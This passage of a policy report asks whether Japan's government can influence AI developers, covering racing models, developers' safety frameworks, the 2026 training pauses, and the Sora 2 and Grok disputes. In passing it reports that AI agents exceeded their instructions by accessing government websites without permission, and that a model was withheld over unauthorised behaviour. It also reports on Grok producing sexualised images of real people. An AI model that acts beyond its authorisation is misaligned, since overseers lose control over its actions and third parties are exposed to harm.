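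Repetition also makes restraint easier. Under the original payoffs, if the firms face the same choice with every new model and one act of racing ends restraint for good, each firm holds back if it values the next round at no less than (2 − r)/3 of the present one. That threshold is 67% without any reputational cost, 61% if r is 0.17 and 44% if r is 0.68, so even a modest penalty can help sustain an agreement. But each firm has to be able to see whether the other is racing, which is hard when training takes place inside private data centres. A firm that expects the next model to settle the contest also has little reason to care about later rounds.

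### The main result of *Racing to the Precipice*

Real developers can cut some safety work without cutting all of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI and each chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

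The other quantities are:

- n, the number of teams.
- μ, the top of the range from which each team draws its capability at random. If μ is high, skill matters more than skimping on safety.
- e, the teams' enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so at e = 1 losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen one time in n. The gain and the cost balance at

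s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the right-hand side is 1 or more. More rivals and more enmity both lower safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
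| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The surprising result is that the race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing about them. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks it would otherwise avoid. For Japan, this is an argument for publishing details of a developer's safeguards and being more careful with test results that show how strong its model is.

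The model assumes that there is one race with one winner, that all the teams dislike each other equally, and that there are no customers, staff or governments to punish a careless team. Real developers sell a series of AI models and can survive coming second, so the percentages are not forecasts.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include reputation in their model, but it is easy to add. If a team loses k for abandoning safety completely, and proportionally less for abandoning some of it, safety becomes μ(1/n + k)/e in the case where nobody knows any team's capability. For two teams with μ and e at 1, a k of 0.1 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.6, whereas a small penalty had no effect in the single-round game. Full safety requires a k of 0.5, half the value of winning with a safe AI, or 0.8 with five teams. This suggests that publicity can improve safety somewhat even when it is far too weak to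 stop a race, provided that outsiders can see how much safety a developer has given up.

### Naming one firm or all of them

Suppose Japan's government publicly criticises only A, and the criticism would reduce A's payoff from racing by 2.5, which is enough to make A hold back. B, which the government has not mentioned, still ignores its advice and races, for a payoff of 3. The public gets little extra safety, because B releases a model with the same dangers anyway.

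Naming A can help B even if it fails to stop A. If A loses 0.68 and three-quarters of that business goes to B, B gains 0.51, though its conduct may be no better than A's. Other developers would learn that they benefit from avoiding the government's attention, which they can do by disclosing less.

If both firms face the same penalty of 2.5, both hold back, so each gets a payoff of 1 and neither incurs the penalty. Each company also learns from an industry-wide warning that its rivals face the same demand, which matters when firms are inclined to copy one another.

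Naming every developer makes the penalty smaller, because customers gain nothing by switching to a supplier on the same list. In the example, only the quarter of the lost business that did not go to B, or 0.17, would still be at risk. So naming all the developers works better when the pressure comes from people who do not need an alternative supplier, such as regulators, staff, or companies that can put off buying AI. Naming one firm is better when its conduct is clearly worse than its rivals', because officials want its customers to leave.

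Officials can combine competition and reputation by testing every major developer against one standard and publishing the results together, as the private scorecards do. The worst performer loses customers, the best gains some, and no developer benefits from escaping scrutiny. This works for improving safeguards but does much less to make developers delay a release, because a customer who wants the newest model will usually buy it from whichever company has released it.

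### What developers' own rules say about rivals

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the safeguards they require before going further. Several allow the company to take fewer precautions if its competitors do.

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework that the first version, from December 2023, did not have. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". The company must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

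Anthropic moved further from its original position. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The policy allowed looser limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. In October 2024 a footnote widened the exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", though it would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 the company dropped the general promise to pause and tied delay to cases where it led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised this retreat, among others, in July.

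Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 likewise warned that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

These clauses can discourage racing. A firm that holds back as long as its rivals do is following the strategy that sustains restraint in the repeated game, and a rival that knows this has a reason not to race. But the clauses also let the least careful developer set the standard. If every developer promised only to stay slightly safer than the worst, safeguards could sink to just above that level. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar process, in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others.

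The clauses weaken any advice Japan sends to one company alone, because that company can point to a competitor that has not complied. OpenAI's conditions are still useful to officials, because the company has promised to announce any adjustment it makes under the exception.

### When developers have accepted delay

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down on their own in the second half of 2026, although the two-firm game with a small reputational cost predicts that no developer will do so.

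| Period | What the company held back | Reason it gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI: some frontier training for two weeks, and a large run until 28 August | Security after the Hugging Face break-in, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in its Astra model |
| 20 September–1 October 2026 | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A need for more safeguards |
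| September 2026 | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of its safety standard |
| November 2026–January 2027 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |

In summer 2026, OpenAI stopped some training after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company used the time to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. Separately, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's own framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The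 stated reasons were therefore security and an internal standard. The standard had a real effect, but the delay was short, as OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, five weeks after the Axios report.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers the pause that began on 20 September, after the company disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 28 September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont called this a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that the company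 would not release the model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited weeks rather than months for a better model.

Jain again cites an internal standard, but the company also had other reasons to be careful. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, linked OpenAI's earlier caution to resignations, viral warnings from former researchers and the security disclosures. Siddiqui also reported that OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that already struggles to serve its customers gives up less by slowing down.

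**Anthropic's pretraining delay.** Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had postponed pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. The delay is therefore the best evidence of the four that a developer will hold back without first being publicly embarrassed.

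Expected regulation is also part of Anthropic's account. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's voluntary steps as showing that it believes in the rules it wants from Congress. Neither company mentioned advice from Japan or any other foreign government among its reasons.

### How much the delays achieve

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this figure is probably slightly too low.

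Both claims can be right because they measure different things. Anthropic may lose several weeks of its lead over OpenAI and Google, but progress towards its next model largely continues because its researchers keep working during the delay. On this estimate, the public gets about one day of extra time for every two or three weeks that Anthropic holds back its training run. A government that persuaded a developer to announce a delay would need to ask which activities had stopped.

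Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested 60-day and 14-day waits in the AI Futures Project's model. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two that he argued in September could greatly reduce the danger. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless.

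Investors, at least, did not treat the announcement as bad for Anthropic. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a newly listed company whose shares had been falling. But if shareholders had expected the delay to let OpenAI take the lead, the price should have dropped. The worked example may therefore overstate the harm a short delay does to a developer.

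### Whether trust or competition explains this conduct

A favourable reading is that developers slow down because they care about being trusted. Amodei gives the fullest case for this view, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, reputation already changes developers' conduct without any government warning.

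Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but points out that candidates may praise a practice to seem like a good fit for Anthropic. He also objects that the strategy works best for the leading company, which gives Anthropic a reason to race so that it can set a good example. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

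The less favourable reading is that developers slow down only briefly and need binding rules to do more. Developers say much of this themselves. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by developers, combined with government measures that change their incentives. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but that limiting the rate of progress required coordination across the industry. He added that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary made much the same point about voluntary efforts to the Cabinet Office's working group.

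The second reading better explains the absence of longer delays. Either concern for trust or fear of another accident could explain pauses of two to six weeks. A delay of several months by a company that was losing ground while its rivals carried on would be good evidence that reputation outweighs competition, but none of the four delays fits that description. A Japanese request for a few more weeks of testing might therefore succeed, especially if the developer already has doubts about its model, but a request for six months probably would not.

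### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's November essay proposes five elements for an American law:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents
- mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations
- independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee
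- a waiting period before a much stronger model can help to build the next one
- measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

He also wants the government to be able to block a release or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk. In the two-firm game, such a law would lower the payoff from racing by more than 2 for every firm at once. The inside evaluators would let each company check that the others were complying, which publicity alone cannot do. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

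Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might want regulation to secure their position and block new competitors. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) noted that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei first proposed to slow it down.

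This argument has some merit. If every developer slows by the same amount, the leader stays ahead, and Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage". A company with Anthropic's revenue can also afford testing and inside evaluators more easily than a new company can.

Other parts of the plan are harder to explain as self-protection. The waiting period applies to models significantly more capable than existing ones, so it falls mostly on the leading developers. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants individual states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and says complying with a federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits. A business that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

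In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) reports that Sacks made a different objection in September, when he asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. They do not need it, as the delays of 2026 show. But in the two-firm game, a company that stops alone gets the worst payoff while its rival keeps racing. The objection is stronger against the less demanding proposals, since any developer can admit evaluators or report incidents without waiting for its competitors.

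Japan could use this distinction under the current Act. Officials could ask every major developer which of the five measures it already follows and publish the answers side by side. A company that has called for all its rivals to disclose serious incidents would find it awkward to refuse to disclose its own.

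## What OpenAI and xAI did when Japan asked them to change

In October 2025 the Japanese government asked OpenAI to stop its video generator, Sora 2, from copying Japanese characters. In January 2026 it asked X, the social network that carries xAI's chatbot Grok, to stop people from using Grok to make fake sexual images. Both times, the company had announced its main restriction before the government made its request public. Since late summer 2026 the government has also had a voluntary code on training data, whose terms developers are less willing to meet.

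### Sora 2 and Japanese characters

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, at first by invitation only. The tool turns a written description into a short video with sound. Users quickly filled the app with characters from shows such as Dragon Ball Z, South Park and SpongeBob SquarePants. OpenAI's initial opt-out policy let people generate a character until its owner asked the company to block it.

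Hollywood talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out, and lawyers predicted copyright suits. Late on Friday 3 October, Sam Altman announced two changes in a blog post that Cartoon Brew reprinted in full. Rights holders would get "more granular control" over their characters, including the option to forbid their use entirely, and OpenAI would try sharing revenue with those who allowed their characters to be used.

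The Cabinet Office contacted OpenAI on Monday 6 October. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for intellectual property strategy, disclosed this on 10 October, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). OpenAI had announced its move towards rights-holder control about three days before the government asked for anything. Some coverage gives the opposite impression. The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2* describes the official warning first and then says Altman "responded" on 4 October.

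Japan may still have had some influence before the formal request. Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawyer and lawmaker in the governing party, had warned of "serious legal and political problems" and suggested that the government could use Article 16 if violations continued. He spoke before Kiuchi's announcement and possibly before Altman's post. Altman praised "the remarkable creative output of Japan" in that post, so OpenAI already knew how popular Japanese characters were on Sora. But the risk of lawsuits was probably a much stronger reason than one lawmaker's warning. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits".

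Ministers referred to the law only vaguely. Masaaki Taira, then digital minister, said on 7 October that the government would require OpenAI to follow Japanese rules but also stressed voluntary compliance, according to a summary of デジタル庁's *平大臣記者会見(令和7年10月7日)* (2025). The request came from the Cabinet Office's intellectual property staff, and the news reports do not describe it as guidance under Article 16.

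Taira said on television on 12 October that the government had asked OpenAI to get permission from rights holders in advance and to let them request the deletion of videos (The Japan Times, 2025). He also wanted a way to pay rights holders. He said OpenAI had complied with the request about deletion. This is the only concession that a minister has publicly credited to the government's request, and it may have been a small one. According to Cartoon Brew, rights holders could already file takedown requests before Altman's post. OpenAI may have made the process easier for Japanese owners, but Taira did not say what had changed.

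### How far OpenAI went

Early evidence on the new controls is mixed. In mid-October, The Decoder wrote that OpenAI was still using an opt-out policy. On 24 October, a member of a government panel on AI and intellectual property, who works on AI for games, said that OpenAI had taken precautions and users could no longer easily generate protected material. He added that the model could undoubtedly still reproduce anime characters, according to the panel's minutes.

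A week later, 17 publishers and other content companies issued a joint statement with the national associations of animators and cartoonists. They pointed out that an OpenAI executive had only hinted at an opt-in system on social media, and that nobody had confirmed it as company policy. All of this could be true at once if OpenAI blocked the best-known characters first and left its general rule unclear.

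The companies that own the characters also wanted more than filters. On 27 October the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), an anti-piracy body founded at the urging of two government agencies, wrote to OpenAI on behalf of its members. CODA's *OpenAI 社に「Sora 2」の運用に関する要望書を提出* (2025) lists two demands:

- OpenAI should not train Sora 2 on members' works without permission.
- It should respond sincerely when members complain that Sora's videos infringe their copyright.

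CODA argued that Japanese law generally requires permission before someone uses a work, and that a company cannot escape liability by offering to stop when the owner objects. This argument is strong for finished videos that closely copy a character, but weaker for training, which Japanese law often allows without permission. A lawyer on the government's panel said that even training on pirated copies would not automatically be illegal.

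CODA's training demand was the better test of reputational pressure because OpenAI had less reason to fear losing in a Japanese court over it. Meeting the demand would also have required OpenAI to change how it develops its models, not just add a filter. There is no public sign that OpenAI agreed.

### Why Sora closed

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said it would shut Sora down. The app and website closed on 26 April and the version for software developers on 24 September, according to the timetable TechInformed reported.

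OpenAI's reasons for discontinuing Sora were commercial. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a lot of computing capacity and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business products as Anthropic and Google caught up. Downloads had fallen 45% by January. The article does not mention Japan. OpenAI was also improving Sora until just before the announcement, expanding the developers' version on 12 March and adding a video editor on 19 March. A company gradually withdrawing a product because of copyright complaints would be unlikely to do that.

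OpenAI told CODA on 27 March that it was closing Sora, three days after it told the public. CODA's *Receipt of Report from OpenAI Regarding the Termination of the "Sora2" Service* calls the closure a "milestone" in CODA's efforts, which included months of talks with the company. OpenAI was short of computers, and Sora was expensive and losing popularity, which is enough to explain the closure. The talks may also have made Sora more troublesome to run, and the character filters may have made it less fun to use.

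OpenAI's deal with Disney is further evidence that OpenAI had its own reasons to give rights holders control. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. A studio would be unlikely to agree to such a deal with a company that let anyone use the studio's characters without permission. The deal collapsed when Sora closed, before any money had changed hands.

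The closure stopped this tool from producing new copies, but it did not settle how OpenAI trains its models. Sora's research team continued to work on simulating the physical world for robotics. CODA warned that other companies were already offering similar video generators. In fiscal 2026, CODA began investigating such services under contract to the economy ministry, which may give the government better evidence for its next request.

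### Grok's sexualised images

On 24 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok could edit images and videos. X users then asked it to undress people in photographs, and it often did. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) analysed 20,000 images that Grok produced on X between 25 December and 1 January, collected without regard to content. It found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, 81% of them women, and that 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18.

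The victims included Japanese celebrities. Tokyo Weekender reported that one user had asked Grok for a picture of an imperial princess in a bikini. X's Japanese subsidiary responded to the growing complaints by threatening to permanently freeze the accounts of users who made illegal content and to work with the police.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2 January 2026 | France calls some of Grok's images "clearly illegal" |
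| 3 January | X blames users and announces no change to Grok |
| By 8 January | X replies to a notice from India's technology ministry |
| Week of 5 January | xAI restricts some image features to paying users |
| By 12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily block Grok |
| 14 January | xAI announces that it has blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing |
| 16 January | Japan discloses its request to X; California orders xAI to stop |
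| 23 January | 35 US attorneys general demand further action |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an inquiry under its Digital Services Act |
| 23 November | Oregon and Virginia sue |

Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, disclosed at a press conference that the Cabinet Office had asked X to improve Grok immediately and to report how it planned to deal with the problem. Officials had also sent X written questions about how it prevented deepfakes and other images that violate privacy, intellectual property or people's control over their own likeness, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026).

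X had not replied. Kaneko (2026), in *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*, reports Onoda as saying that if nothing improved, the government would promptly examine "all possible options, including legal measures". Bernama's *Japan calls on X to take measures against AI-generated sexualised images* (2026), which carries a Kyodo report, says the government might next issue guidance under the AI Promotion Act. That would have been a modest step, since X could have lawfully declined the guidance too.

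X's silence on 16 January is hard to interpret because the reports do not date the letter. X may have ignored it for two weeks or received it the day before. No later reply or formal guidance appears to be public. X did answer the Indian ministry's request, which Storyboard18's *X responds to MeitY notice on Grok misuse* (2026) describes as a notice, and promised to remove accounts that broke its rules. So it was willing to write to at least some governments about Grok.

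X's silence is more discouraging for Japan for two reasons. First, answering a few questions is far easier than redesigning a product. X's lawyers may have worried that investigators elsewhere would use the answers against the company, but that concern didn't stop it from answering India. Second, X has a great deal to lose in Japan, where tens of millions of people reportedly use it. If a large local audience were enough to make a company cooperate, X should have been among the quickest to reply.

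The main restriction is also difficult to credit to Japan. When xAI announced it, two countries had already blocked Grok, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, was formally investigating X, and California's attorney general was looking into xAI. The Cabinet Office may have written before 14 January, but it was one of many authorities asking for much the same thing, and several others could impose penalties.

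Part of xAI's response favoured countries with clear prohibitions. xAI said it would also use people's locations to stop Grok from generating images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", but it did not list the countries. Under such a rule, a country gets the extra protection only if its law prohibits the images, even if its government has strongly advised against them.

### Whether Grok's restrictions worked

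The first restriction did not satisfy governments. In the UK government's *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool*, Liz Kendall called it an insult that people could still make such images if they paid. She welcomed the broader block of 14 January, but Ofcom continued its investigation, according to City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*. Two days after the block, Onoda said people could still create the images and that this might require further measures. The following week, the 35 attorneys general also asked for further action.

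In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, in separate state courts. They accuse it of ignoring normal safeguards to make Grok stand out from its rivals, promoting a "Spicy" mode that produced sexual images, and falsely telling consumers that it had strong protections. They want the courts to stop this conduct, impose civil penalties and make the company give up the profits it made from the conduct. The lawsuits show that the legal dispute continued, but they are weaker evidence of how Grok behaved by then.

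The suits cite estimates by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, that Grok posted about 3 million sexual images on X between 29 December and 8 January, or about 190 a minute. Some 23,000 of them appeared to show children, or one every 41 seconds. About 30% of the images of children that the group identified were still public more than a week later, and many "deleted" images remained available at another address, according to ITmedia NEWS's *SpaceXをオレゴン州とバージニア州が提訴 Grokの性的画像生成で* (2026).

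The count ends six days before the 14 January block, so it cannot show whether the block worked. On the day of the suits, X's safety account said the company had quickly strengthened its protections and now checks every prompt before generating an image and every result afterwards. It blamed people who deliberately evade these checks. To test the company's account, someone would need to repeat the January counts with the same methods.

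The restrictions probably made casual abuse harder, but they did not end it immediately. It is unclear whether they later ended most of it. Japan's government is no better placed to say than anyone else, because it has published neither answers from X nor tests of its own.

### The code on training data

The Sora dispute influenced a broader effort to make developers disclose their training data. Officials had planned disclosure guidelines since before Sora 2 appeared, and the government's panel discussed the problem at its meeting on 24 October 2025. The panel received a first draft, the "Principle Code", on 12 December, according to 内閣府's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第10回）* (2025). The government adopted the code in late summer 2026, after the Sora app had closed.

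The code covers generative AI providers in Japan and foreign companies that serve the Japanese market. The draft described in Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* asks them to:

- publish an overview of the programs that collect their data from the web
- avoid collecting data from pirate sites
- tell rights holders and users, on request and under certain conditions, whether particular works are in the training data
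- set up a system to tell users whether the training data included works similar to what the AI generated.

Companies don't have to reveal trade secrets or security information. Those that decline to follow the code face no penalty, but the government will ask them to explain why.

Under the code, officials also plan to publish a list of the companies that comply, with links to their disclosures, and to accept responses from about autumn 2026, according to *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026). Readers could see which companies were missing, so officials would avoid some of the legal difficulty of naming a company for refusing. A place on the list might also help a company win cautious Japanese customers.

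By 5 December 2026 the government did not appear to have published the list, so there was no official record of whether OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI had responded. The first responses were due only that autumn, and officials may still have been checking them, so it was too early to conclude that any of the companies had refused.

Amber V reports that many people in Japan welcomed the code but doubted that large foreign developers would follow rules without penalties. The code also gives those developers a reason to withhold information. For example, a rights holder who finds an AI-generated image online that resembles their work, and starts preparing a lawsuit, can ask a company whether it trained on that work. Confirming that it did would give the rights holder evidence, while a company that cites trade secrets only has to explain its refusal.

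One legal scholar on the government's panel had predicted this, warning that developers would disclose as little as possible if the main purpose was to help rights holders sue. He recommended presenting disclosure as a way to let customers use AI with confidence. The chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, who also sat on the panel, called full disclosure unrealistic because developers often use huge ready-made datasets and cannot trace every item. Another scholar said that full disclosure would cost too much but that disclosure as a mere formality would be pointless.

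These objections are strongest against the requests about individual works. A developer can easily say which programs collect its data and whether it excludes known pirate sites, though officials would still have to trust its answers.

### What changed, and what it cost

Separating the individual demands gives a less flattering picture of Japan's influence than counting Sora and Grok as two successes:

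| Demand | Kind of change | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sora: get permission before using characters | Product | OpenAI announced more control for owners before Japan's request; publishers still doubted the policy four weeks later |
| Sora: delete videos on request | Product | Taira said OpenAI complied; some takedown process already existed |
| Sora: stop unlicensed training on CODA members' works | Development | No public sign of agreement |
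| Grok: stop sexualised edits of real people | Product | xAI announced a block two days before Japan disclosed its request |
| Grok: answer the Cabinet Office's questions | Information | No reply by 16 January, and none appears to be public since |
| Code: disclose training data | Information about development | No list of complying companies by 5 December |

OpenAI and xAI changed only their products, and most of the changes probably did little harm to their businesses. They could add filters without retraining their models from scratch or delaying the next ones. The filters did remove features that attracted users, and xAI had advertised that Grok would make sexual content. Closing Sora was a much bigger step, but OpenAI expected to benefit by freeing scarce computers for other work.

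Neither case involved delaying a model, and Japan did not ask for a delay, so the cases provide no direct evidence on whether Japanese advice could slow a dangerous release. The bill that a Cabinet Office working group outlined in November 2026 would not obviously have helped with Sora or Grok. According to 日本時事新聞, it is meant for powerful AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons.

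### How much Japan contributed

Copyright law explains much of what OpenAI did with Sora. American studios could sue for large sums, and OpenAI also wanted to do business with them. AP (2026) reported that OpenAI also cracked down on videos of figures such as Martin Luther King Jr., but only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union. The Japanese request may have led OpenAI to block anime characters sooner or more thoroughly than it otherwise would have, but no one has published measurements that would show whether it did.

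Foreign law explains most of xAI's response over Grok. Japan's complaint was one of many, and xAI had little reason to treat it as decisive. The best argument for Japan's influence is that many complaints together may have achieved what no single one could, since a company may be able to ignore two or three governments but not twenty. In that case Japan deserves a small share of the credit, although the result still depended on other countries being ready to block Grok or fine xAI.

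A simple calculation shows why these successes say so little. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Japanese requests work and that they do not. The percentages here are invented. When a company already faces lawsuits and foreign investigations, it makes the change 90% of the time if Japanese requests do not work and 95% of the time if they do. On seeing the company change, the observer should raise the probability that requests work from 50% to

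0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

If the company had not changed, the probability that requests work would have fallen to 33%, so a refusal is much more informative here than a success. Now suppose Japan is the only government asking, and the company changes 10% of the time if requests do not work and 60% of the time if they do. A change would then raise the probability from 50% to 86%.

### What a fair test would need

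Japan could learn more from its next request by asking for something that no other government has demanded and that no court is likely to order. It would also have to publish the date and exact wording of the request, set a deadline, and report a refusal as openly as a success. X's silence is hard to interpret largely because the Cabinet Office did not take these steps.

Officials also need measurements from before and after their request. Suppose they ask a video generator for 200 well-known Japanese characters and 200 American ones, and it blocks 20% of each group. They then ask the company to protect Japanese characters. A month later, the tool blocks 80% of the Japanese characters and 70% of the American ones. The rate rose by 60 percentage points for Japanese characters and 50 for American ones, which suggests that 50 of the 60 points would have come without the request. The request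 might account for the other 10. Repeating the test on a tool from a rival company that officials had not contacted would help to show whether the whole industry was changing.

A request about development would be a harder and more useful test. Officials could ask a company to run an extra safety evaluation before release, or to postpone a release until it fixed a particular fault. They would need evidence of the company's original schedule, since the company could otherwise present a delay it had already planned as a concession to Japan.

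Officials could use the training-data code to run part of such a test now. Developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe already have to disclose information about their training data there, so a company that responded to Japan with a link to its European disclosure would show little about Japan's influence. Officials could compare each company's Japanese response with its European one and publish the differences. If OpenAI or Google told a Japanese manga publisher whether its works were in the training data, without a court order or European rule requiring it, that would be better evidence for voluntary enforcement than anything that happened with Sora or Grok.

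## What follows when a developer refuses

When a developer rejects guidance under the AI Promotion Act, the government's harshest available response is publicity. This weakens even its private requests, because a company will consider what could happen if it refuses them.

### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, gives the best-known account of why a next step matters. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries persuasion. If the firm refuses, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the firm's licence and finally permanent revocation. When the firm cooperates, the regulator moves back down.

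Ayres and Braithwaite reasoned that a regulator usually can't tell in advance which firms want to behave well and which will do only what is profitable. Punishing everyone from the start antagonises the well-meaning firms, while relying on persuasion alone lets the others do as they like. A regulator that starts gently and escalates after a refusal can treat each firm according to its conduct. Firms that can see harsher measures ahead tend to settle early, so most cases end at the gentlest level.

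Intermediate sanctions matter too. A regulator that can only close a company will rarely do so over an ordinary fault, and the company knows this.

In the worked example of a developer with annual revenue of 100, being named cost the company 0.68 and delaying a model cost 2. Even if naming were certain, the missing step, a further penalty, would have to cost the company at least 1.32 before the delay made financial sense. For a company of Anthropic's size, that is about $900 million.

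Many Japanese laws set out an enforcement pyramid, usually a recommendation, then publication, an order and finally a penalty. Under a 2020 law on large digital platforms, for example, the economy minister recommends a change and publishes the recommendation. If the company does not comply and has no good reason, the minister can order it to, and disobeying the order can lead to a fine of up to 1 million yen. The sequence varies between laws, and the privacy regulator can publicise a company's defiance only after the company has disobeyed an order. The AI Promotion Act stops at guidance, which comes before all of these steps.

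The theory has limits here because Braithwaite studied industries such as coal mining and nursing homes, where inspectors can visit the premises and the business cannot easily operate from another country. A frontier developer trains its models in data centres outside Japan and needs no Japanese licence to do so.

### Whether other laws already supply the next step

Defenders of the current Act can reply that harsher measures exist in other statutes:

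- **Privacy.** The Personal Information Protection Commission can issue binding orders. In June 2023 it publicly cautioned OpenAI about collecting sensitive personal data without consent and said it might take further action. This was a caution, not a finding that OpenAI had broken the law.
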